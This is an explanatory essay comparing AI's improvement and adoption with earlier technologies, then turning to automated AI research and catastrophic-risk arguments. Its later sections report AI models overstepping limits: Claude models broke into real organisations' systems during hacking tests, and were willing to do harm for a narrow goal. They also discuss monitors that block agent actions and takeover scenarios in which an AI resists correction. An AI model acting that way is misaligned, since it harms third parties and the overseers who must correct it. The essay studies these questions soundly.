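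Zitron's original case was also more reasonable than its conclusion. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* correctly points out that in early 2024 many companies were admitting that AI hadn't yet added to their revenue, and that AI firms were betting their investors' money on large improvements. The bet then succeeded, at least technically, and The Argument complains that Zitron kept his conclusion but changed his reasons, from weak products in 2024 to alleged fraud in 2026. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* reports that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he replied that he had learned a lot in those two years. But Luu's list of his errors runs until November 2025, and most of his later predictions either can't be tested or haven't come due.

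His defenders reply that nobody can time the end of a bubble. That is a fair defense of a prediction about AI companies' share prices, but not of a claim that the models themselves would stop improving.

### Altman's forecast

Altman's forecast has held up much better than Zitron's, though it was vague enough to be easy to meet. He said AI would be "much better" in a few years and "pretty remarkable" in a decade, but gave no numbers. Combs reported that he told the same audience he found it difficult to imagine how good the future of AI would be. Still, Zitron was predicting the opposite at the time, and Altman was right. Most people would already call a machine that solves a Millennium Prize problem remarkable, so the second half of Altman's forecast came true about seven years early.

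His comparison with the cellphone holds up less well. The phone took 24 years to get from the DynaTAC to the iPhone, and language models have improved faster than that. The comparison also suggested that AI's faults would fade together, as the phone's did, and Altman said much the same in Dubai when he argued that a smarter model is better at everything. Someone who took that literally in 2024 and planned to stop double-checking AI's facts by now would be much safer doing so with Gemini 4 Argon than with the latest model from Altman's company.

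## How fast each technology spread and paid off

Fixing a technology's faults and putting it to use are separate jobs, and different people do them. Engineers could build good electric motors by the early 1890s, but American factories didn't get half of their power from them until about 1920. Likewise, a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem won't change how a hospital works until the staff find a use for it. So even if the predictive version of the early-shortcomings argument is right, it doesn't show how long AI will take to spread or when the economy will benefit.

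### Counting users

The best American figures on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, come from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). In 1984 the Census Bureau began asking workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. To compare generative AI with the PC, the three economists copied the format and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also asked about use outside work.

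They put these questions to about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 in each round, through an online panel that pays around two dollars per survey. People choose to join the panel, so the sample isn't random, and the economists weight the answers to correct for this. For example, people with no education beyond high school were 37% of the population but only 33% of the sample, so each of them counted as roughly 1.1 people. Panel members may also like technology more than other people do, which weighting can't correct. But a Pew survey that sampled postal addresses, and included people without internet access, found that 27% of the same age group had used ChatGPT by February 2024. The panel's figure later that year was 29%, which doesn't seem much too high.

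In late 2024, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI at work or elsewhere. Among workers, 26.5% used it for their job, though only 9% did so every workday. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the overall figure for that period to 45%. By the spring of 2026, overall use had reached 61.8%, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

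Other surveys produce very different numbers because they count different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three estimates for the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three can be roughly right, since large firms are more likely to adopt AI and each employs far more people. The Census Bureau's adoption figure for firms rose from 10% in October 2025 to 17% a month later, mostly because the bureau had changed its question to ask about AI in any part of the business, not just in producing goods or services.

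### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare electricity, the PC, the internet and generative AI at equal ages, counting from what they consider each technology's first usable product:

| Technology | First usable product | Use at work | Time to reach about 40% at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Niagara transmission line (1896) | A tenth of factory power after 8 years | 26 years |
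| PC | Apple II and two rivals (1977) | 25% of workers after 7 years, 46% after 16 | 22 years |
| Internet | Commercial opening (1995) | 16% of workers after 2 years, 42% after 6 | 5 years |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model (2019) | 33% of workers after 5 years, 45% after 7 | 5 to 6 years |

At work, generative AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the PC.

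The last column is less reliable. Esposito and Zhang say that 39% to 45% of adults were using generative AI at home in its fifth and sixth years, but those figures, which come from the two versions of the survey paper, include use at work. Outside work, the 2024 figure was about 34%. The older technologies' figures are shares of households, so a single PC user was enough to count a household of four. The first problem overstates AI's relative speed, but the second understates it, and overall AI use has since passed 60%, so AI probably did spread unusually fast.

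New technologies have been spreading faster for a century, so we would expect a recent one to spread faster than the PC did. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolated the historical trend to 2022 and estimated a typical adoption time of about ten years. ChatGPT spread much faster than that, with a tenth of Americans using it weekly within two years and 30% about six months later.

### The choice of starting date

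Esposito and Zhang start the PC's clock in 1977 and AI's in 2019. Bick and colleagues start the PC's in 1981, with the IBM PC, and AI's in 2022, with ChatGPT. To see how much this matters, take the time each technology needed to reach about 45% of workers, which the PC did in 1993 and generative AI in 2026:

- Counting from 1981 and 2022, the PC took 12 years and AI about three and a half, so AI was more than three times as fast.
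- Counting from 1977 and 2019, the PC took 16 years and AI took seven, so AI was a little over twice as fast.

AI comes out ahead either way. The comparison with the internet is more open to dispute, because both technologies have a long history before their first popular product. AI could date from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The internet could date from 1969, when its predecessor, ARPANET, carried its first message, from 1983, when ARPANET adopted the internet's present rules, or from 1993, when Mosaic, the first popular graphical web browser, came out.

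About 60% of Americans used the internet by 2002, and about the same share of working-age adults used generative AI by 2026. Dividing the internet's time by AI's gives the number of times as fast AI was:

| AI's starting date | Internet from 1969 | Internet from 1983 | Internet from 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2012 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

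AI can look anywhere from nine times as fast as the internet to almost eight times as slow, depending on the starting date chosen for each. Starting both from similar events narrows the range. AI took about twice as long as the internet when measured from the founding of each field (1956 for AI and 1969 for the internet), half as long from the technical design now in use (2017 and 1983), and less than half as long from the first product with mass appeal (2022 and 1993).

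The launch dates are better for measuring how quickly the public takes up a product that already works. The earlier dates are better for measuring how long engineers need to overcome a technology's early faults, because engineers spent the years before the launch working on them.

### Does using a free product prove anything?

The cheapest IBM PC cost about $5,500 in 2025 dollars, so its buyers must have expected to benefit a good deal from it. Trying ChatGPT is free and takes a minute on a device that most people already own, so many people might use it without getting much from it. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that similar rates of use at work don't necessarily imply similar benefits.

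One reply is that a purchase shows only what the buyer expected from the product. Many early home computers ended up in closets, yet the households that owned them still counted as adopters. People who keep returning to a free service already know what it does for them, and they choose to spend time on it. The internet is also a closer comparison to AI than the PC is because, like AI, it ran on equipment that many people already had, though they still needed a modem and a subscription.

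Free access also makes not using AI better evidence of a lack of interest. Someone without a PC in 1984 may have wanted one but lacked the money. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew finding that 51% of American adults don't use AI chatbots, and that 60% of those cite a lack of interest rather than a lack of access or skill. So about three in ten American adults could probably use a chatbot for free but aren't interested.

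How much people use AI would be better evidence of its value. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, workers were using it for 6.3% of their hours by the spring of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024, and thought that it saved them another 2.2%. If their estimates are right, AI cut the time these tasks took by about a quarter, from 8.5 hours in every 100 to 6.3, but the tasks were only a small part of the week. People also aren't very good at judging how long a job would have taken some other way.

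Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current use of generative AI "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it. But for every specific task they asked about, at most 70% of the people doing it used AI. In the same study, workers who had used AI for longer used it for more of their tasks, so use may deepen as people gain experience.

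### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for years, yet American productivity, or output per hour of work, was growing at only about 1.5% a year. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David proposed an explanation based on the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came from giving every machine its own small motor. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put up lighter single-story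 buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. The economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe later built on David's account and found that the largest gains came after firms had learned how to reorganize, according to Rinehart's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

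Reorganizing can even lower measured productivity for a while. If 3 workers in 100 spend a year planning a new layout, the firm pays for their hours but sells nothing extra, so its output per hour falls by about 3% until the new layout is running. RAND points out that national accounts also largely miss the value of free services such as search engines and chatbots.

Within a few years, David's explanation looked plausible. From 1995, American productivity growth roughly doubled to almost 3% a year, and it stayed high for about a decade. Output per hour doubles in 23 years at 3% annual growth, compared with 47 years at 1.5%. Economists trace much of the faster growth to the makers of chips and computers, and to retailers and wholesalers that had reorganized around computers.

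People often cite the paradox to defend AI against disappointing statistics. But a lack of measurable gains in the first few years, like large early faults, is little evidence either way. Esposito and Zhang face the same difficulty with employment, because the payroll data so far would look the same whether AI had a slow effect or none.

### AI in the productivity figures

American productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the faster growth.

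Most people who have looked closely at the recent pickup in US productivity growth think AI has had little to do with it so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues on the Federal Reserve staff judge AI's effect to be small and note that the pickup mostly began before generative AI was in wide use. Philip Luck makes a more detailed case in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He thinks companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the surplus shrink, which raises output per hour without any new technology. In the late 1990s, output growth jumped from 3% a year to 5%. From 2022 to 2025, by contrast, output grew at about its old pace, while growth in hours worked slowed sharply.

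Luck also tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, and none predicted which industries' productivity had accelerated by 2024. This is weaker evidence against an effect of AI than it seems, because exposure is a poor guide to use. In the 2026 survey paper, exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual use among occupations. Bick, Blandin, Deming and others compared industries by how many workers used AI. They found faster productivity growth where use was higher, in both Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth, and industries that were already doing well may have been quicker to try AI.

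The time savings that workers report suggest how large an effect to look for. Bick and colleagues estimated that saving 1.4% of all work hours could raise productivity by 1.1%. On the same reasoning, the latest figure of 2.2% of hours implies a gain of about 1.7%, or half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. That would be a big effect, but it could easily be missed in the data, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its annualized productivity growth figure for a single quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%. The 1.7% estimate is also likely to be too high, because some workers will have spent the saved time on longer breaks. Executives seem to overestimate the gains as well. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that the gains executives perceived were larger than those in their companies' figures.

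In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, separates the effect of using AI from the effect of building it. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much data center construction had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. He estimated that GDP was therefore only about 0.3% higher, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. These gains come from extra spending and would have happened even if the finished data centers were useless. Furman believes AI is also starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

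Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI is much easier to see in offices than in productivity statistics, as computers were when Solow made his remark in 1987. AI has reached this point sooner, since PCs had already been on sale for ten years by then.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept the comparison between AI and earlier technologies, but they use it to forecast much slower change than most people who make it. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they call even electricity and the internet "normal", so the word isn't meant to belittle AI. In a talk of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

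Their reason is that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it affects society. In remarks printed by the technology publisher O’Reilly, Narayanan counts four, which run roughly as follows:

1. **Invention.** Researchers build a more capable model.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn it into products. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool.
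3. **Early adoption.** Lawyers try the tool and learn what it can and can't do.
4. **Adaptation.** Law firms change how they train and bill, and courts and insurers change their rules.

Better models speed up the first stage and perhaps the second. The later stages depend on how fast people change their habits and organizations change their structure, which training a larger model can't speed up much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so they expect their argument to hold even if AI learns to improve itself. They also apply the argument to safety.

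The history of the productivity paradox suggests a rough date for their forecast. Productivity took off 18 years after the first mass-market PCs, and the same wait from GPT-2 would end in 2037. Counting from the IBM PC and ChatGPT instead gives a 14-year wait ending in 2036, so the choice of starting date makes little difference. Electricity's productivity gains came about 25 years after the Niagara line, and a similar wait for AI would end in the mid-2040s. Two cases are far too few for a base rate, but "decades" is a reasonable reading of them.

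Early adoption has been faster than this account would suggest, with more than 60% of working-age Americans using generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that trying a chatbot is the easy part, and the shallow use of AI at work supports them. Covello's complaint about badly organized company data also concerns adaptation, as did many of the delays to self-driving cars once the cars could drive.

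AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work of adopting it. A factory owner in 1905 had to find one of the few engineers who knew how to lay out an electric factory. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) credits the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI might now do the work of those skilled workers. An AI agent can already rewrite old software, and one that operates ordinary programs as a person does may let a firm put off redesigning anything. If this is right, AI will take less time to spread and pay off than electricity and the PC did.

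New firms could also avoid the problem, since they have nothing to reorganize. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which generative AI raised the rate of new business formation by 10% to 20% in the industries where it helps founders most. But their history of the computer age suggests that this also takes a long time. Firms founded in 1978 or later took until 1998 to reach 42% of American payroll employment.

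AI can shorten some delays in its own adoption more than others. Suppose a hospital needs four years to connect an AI system to its records, three to retrain its staff and five for trials, approvals and insurance. If AI makes the connection work ten times as fast and the retraining twice as fast, the total falls from 12 years to about 7. Even much better AI couldn't bring it below 5 unless regulators and insurers also agreed to move faster. A two-person software company has almost none of these delays. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about hospitals and courts but too cautious about software, where programmers adopted AI within a couple of years.

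## Where AI may differ in kind: automated research and failures that cannot be undone

Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think any comparison with electricity or the PC makes AI look too ordinary. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that they may be right about slow adoption, but attributes the slowness to institutions rather than to AI. Earlier inventions gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. The essay adds that an argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than past ones.

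That warning is fair, but AI could differ from every earlier technology and still have faults that are no harder or easier to fix. Two of the differences critics mention are relevant to the early-shortcomings argument, however. AI can help build better AI, which could make progress much faster than any precedent suggests. And a sufficiently powerful AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to repair it.

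### Computers that helped to design computers

Automated research has a partial precedent in chip design. Intel's first microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and engineers laid it out by hand. By the 1980s software was placing components and routing the wires between them, and nobody could now design a chip with tens of billions of transistors without it. Each generation of computers helped to produce the next, yet the doubling time in Moore's law stayed at about two years. The work got harder about as fast as the tools got better, and chipmakers also needed many more researchers.

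Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how long each generation takes compared with the one before. Call that ratio q. If the first generation takes 24 months, then n generations take

24 × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) months.

For chips, each generation took about as long as the one before (q was about 1), so ten generations took 240 months. If each took only 0.8 times as long as the one before (q = 0.8), ten would take 107 months. Even an endless series would fit into 24/(1 − 0.8) = 120 months, though something would stop it before then. If q were 1.1, because each step added more difficulty than help, ten generations would take 382 months.

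Chip-design software is a weak guide to the value of q for AI, because it only did what engineers had already specified. It could route a million wires but could not suggest what kind of transistor to try next. AI agents can write experiments, run them and suggest the next one. Three sets of figures on how much this helps came out in the autumn of 2026.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most thorough assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast as in the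 earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice.

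The evidence warrants caution. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help rivals speed up too.

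METR seems fairly trustworthy here. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. thezvi adds that its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers. In informal polls, users of its best internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but the two figures don't contradict each other. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

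overall speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

With k = 12, an overall speed-up of 2 requires s to be about 55%. The other 45% would be things like waiting for experiments to finish. Even infinitely fast help with the 55% would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2, and further acceleration would depend on shrinking the other 45%. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the work and is not confident.

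Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

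Anthropic's own models did the rating, from Slack messages and other records, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the direction. It also measures a share of work, not a speed. If the 26% had taken no time and nothing else had gone faster, research would have been 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The history of self-driving cars is a reason to expect the last stage of automation to take longer than this extrapolation suggests, since the remaining tasks are the hardest for AI.

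By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. According to a Russian news article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. The article also says that an internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

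The ratio of those two rates is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. A speed-up of that size could easily go undetected in a few months of data, so "not significant" here means that Google couldn't tell whether there was one. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, was less cautious in late November, when he credited recursive self-improvement for its faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Neither statement is strong evidence, because a company has a motive to sound calm in a safety report and impressive in a newspaper interview.

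For someone forecasting from slower technologies, each figure implies a different correction. Suppose that fixing some fault would take ten years at the old pace:

| Evidence | Pace compared with before | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, central estimate | 2 | 5 years |
| METR on Anthropic, plausible range | 1.3 to 3 | 3.3 to 7.7 years |
| Claude leads 26% of the work (no other gains) | 1.35 | 7.4 years |
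| Google DeepMind's index | 1.3, or possibly no change | 7.7 to 10 years |

These estimates assume that the pace stays constant. If it doubled every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the normal pace, ten years of progress would take two and a half years. Forecasts based on how long phones or computers took could then be wrong by far more than their usual margin of error.

The correction applies only to faults that shrink as models get better at well-specified tasks. Hallucination has not reliably shrunk in this way, and faster research does not by itself shorten a hospital's wait for its insurer. Faster research also does not make failures less serious, and the critics' second claim is about failures.

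### The Morris worm

People usually made earlier technologies safer after public failures. For example, on the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. It got in by guessing passwords, by using settings that let users on one computer log in to another without a password, and by exploiting mistakes in two common programs. One of those programs set aside room for 512 characters of input but didn't check how many had arrived. The worm sent 536, and the extra characters overwrote part of the memory and made the computer run the worm's instructions.

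The worm deleted nothing, but a design error let copies of it build up and slow computers down. A copy that reached an already infected computer was supposed to stop, but Morris expected administrators to fake the sign of infection, so he made one copy in seven keep running anyway. A computer that received 70 copies would end up running about ten of them. By the next morning, perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet were too slow to use.

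Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within about a day, and most sites recovered within several days. A friend of Morris had posted instructions for stopping it during the first night, but few people saw them in time because the network was jammed and many sites had disconnected. Nobody had the job of coordinating a response, so within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid for a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University, called CERT, to do it. Many other countries later set up similar teams. In 1990 a court convicted Morris under a new computer crime law and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

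The underlying mistake lasted much longer. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer used another unchecked input to infect about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft did not build general protection against such attacks into Windows until 2004. People closed the particular holes in days, but widespread defenses against that kind of hole took more than fifteen years, and attackers still find new ones.

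Recovery from the 1988 worm, the sort of history that makes people relaxed about AI's failures, depended on some favorable conditions. Nine computers in ten still worked. The worm's behavior did not change as people studied it, and anyone with an infected machine could unplug it.

### The argument that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argue that none of those conditions would hold for a powerful enough AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish the time before an AI could overpower people from the time after. The argument can be set out in four steps:

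1. If progress continues, developers will build an AI that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. Until then, they can test their safety methods only on AIs that could not.
3. Methods that work on the weaker systems may fail on the stronger one, for reasons that nobody notices in advance.
4. If they do fail, the AI can prevent people from switching it off or correcting it.

The methods therefore have to work the first time they matter. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve after launch. NASA lost contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982 because a command meant to help its aging batteries overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna. The engineers soon understood the mistake, but without contact they couldn't correct it.

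Korzekwa found that the first version of a major invention is almost always terrible, which is reassuring as long as there will be a second version. If the argument is right and there may not be one for AI, the finding is a reason for alarm. Each further example of a bad first model that engineers later fixed then strengthens the case for alarm, because it is more evidence that first versions are bad.

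Some past failures could not be undone for their victims, but other people survived to fix the technology. After the fatal Concorde crash, engineers lined the fuel tanks and fitted tougher tires. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with an AI failure that would kill the people who could make such fixes.

The weakest steps are the third and the first. Step 3 is only that the methods *may* fail, but the book's title is justified only if they almost certainly will. The book argues that developers grow an AI's goals through training and can't specify them directly, so a very capable system's goals would almost certainly differ from what anyone intended. Someone could accept the book's view of the stakes and still put the chance of failure at 10%, which would be a terrible risk but far from a near-certainty. Step 1 is weak because it assumes that one system could gain a decisive lead over people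 who have other AI systems on their side.

### The reply: resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption. They argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Companies, courts and regulators can intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects on society. The external limits Narayanan and Kapoor count on include the permissions and physical access that people give an AI.

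They recommend resilience, which means preparing to absorb and correct failures, including ones nobody predicted. They don't trust predictions of AI's social effects. Kokotajlo, for instance, forecast AI's technical progress from 2021 very accurately but mostly got its social effects wrong, as he later agreed. CERT is a good example of resilience because it helped against later attacks that nobody had foreseen in 1988. Gradual deployment helps in a similar way, since a company that finds its AI unreliable at ordering office supplies is unlikely to let it run a factory.

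Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing goals its makers never intended, by far the most speculative of AI's risks. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The true chance was always either 0 or 100%, and better measurements showed which. The chance of a nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that have not happened yet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the risk from AI is more like that of nuclear war. Another difficulty with the asteroid comparison is that astronomers could settle the matter without waiting for an impact, whereas if step 2 above is right, no test on a weaker AI can fully settle how a stronger one will behave.

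Yudkowsky and Soares must assume that the dangerous AI will still have its faults when it arrives, and that people will not have learned enough from earlier, smaller failures to prevent the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor must assume that no failure, in any generation of AI, will be large enough to stop the outside controls from working. If each generation carried a 1% risk of an unrecoverable failure, the risk over twenty generations would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

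They also have to assume that the people controlling the AI stay useful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of chess, where Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. The essay estimates that the person had become useless by about 2013. Supervising an AI differs from playing alongside it, because a supervisor only has to notice bad moves, not find better ones. But noticing them also gets harder as the gap between the AI's ability and the supervisor's widens.

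Automated research challenges this reply, although Narayanan and Kapoor intend it to hold even for self-improving AI. Much of Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A company that uses a model this heavily has deployed it, even if the public cannot buy it, and courts and regulators have little chance to intervene at that stage. Faster progress would also leave less time to learn from failures. Software makers took fifteen years to deal with unchecked inputs, and many generations of AI would appear in that time.

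### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, real failures gave the two sides concrete cases to debate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all of these tests, the safeguards on Anthropic's public models were turned off.

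The incidents all happened in testing, which counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment. Controls outside the model failed, as well as the model itself. One break-in happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A wider search of 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

On the other hand, these failures were recoverable, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Anthropic notified the affected organizations, and the UK institute stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model in the January case had tried eight times to abandon an impossible task but had no way to do so. Test designers can easily fix that. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they also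 expect failures to be recoverable until AI is powerful enough to resist correction. These models were not trying to escape, and nobody needed to overpower them.

Changing the test setup is much easier than changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the four incidents to a security failure and two faults in the models. The models reasoned toward the conclusion that suited the task, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic had described both faults in reports on earlier models but had not fixed them. It says that many of the behaviors in the January case have changed considerably in later generations, but it was more worried by the other three incidents, which involved later or more capable models. Four cases are too few to show a trend, but they do not support the idea that safety faults fade as models become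 more capable.

### Does safety training carry over?

Safety training has no check as good as the software that checks a model's arithmetic or code. Developers can score how a model behaves in tests, but they want to know how it will behave in situations no test covers.

Rare faults are hard to find even in ordinary use. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars, ruling out a rate of one serious misstep per million decisions would take about three million runs without one, under conditions that resembled real use. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so that rate would still have meant about a thousand missteps that month. The company's monitors check every action before an agent carries it out, and they blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of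 them. These checks provide practical resilience, but they rely on AI for nearly all of the monitoring.

The best hope is training that changes behavior well beyond the examples used. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports such training in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

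That last result matters most for judging whether a safety fault has gone. A developer who saw only the test score would have thought that both methods worked. A better score on a safety test may therefore not be as good a sign of improvement as a better score in arithmetic, where a model that gets new problems right has plainly learned something.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because one kind of training can generalize in one set of experiments even if most kinds don't. But Lindsey's judgment is broader, and it comes from a company that has good reason to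 want the opposite to be true.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider training that generalizes poorly a minor problem, because engineers can correct each new misbehavior as it appears, much as software companies issue monthly security fixes. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to the whole problem, because good behavior would matter most when an AI could get away with anything, and developers can't safely create that situation to train on it.
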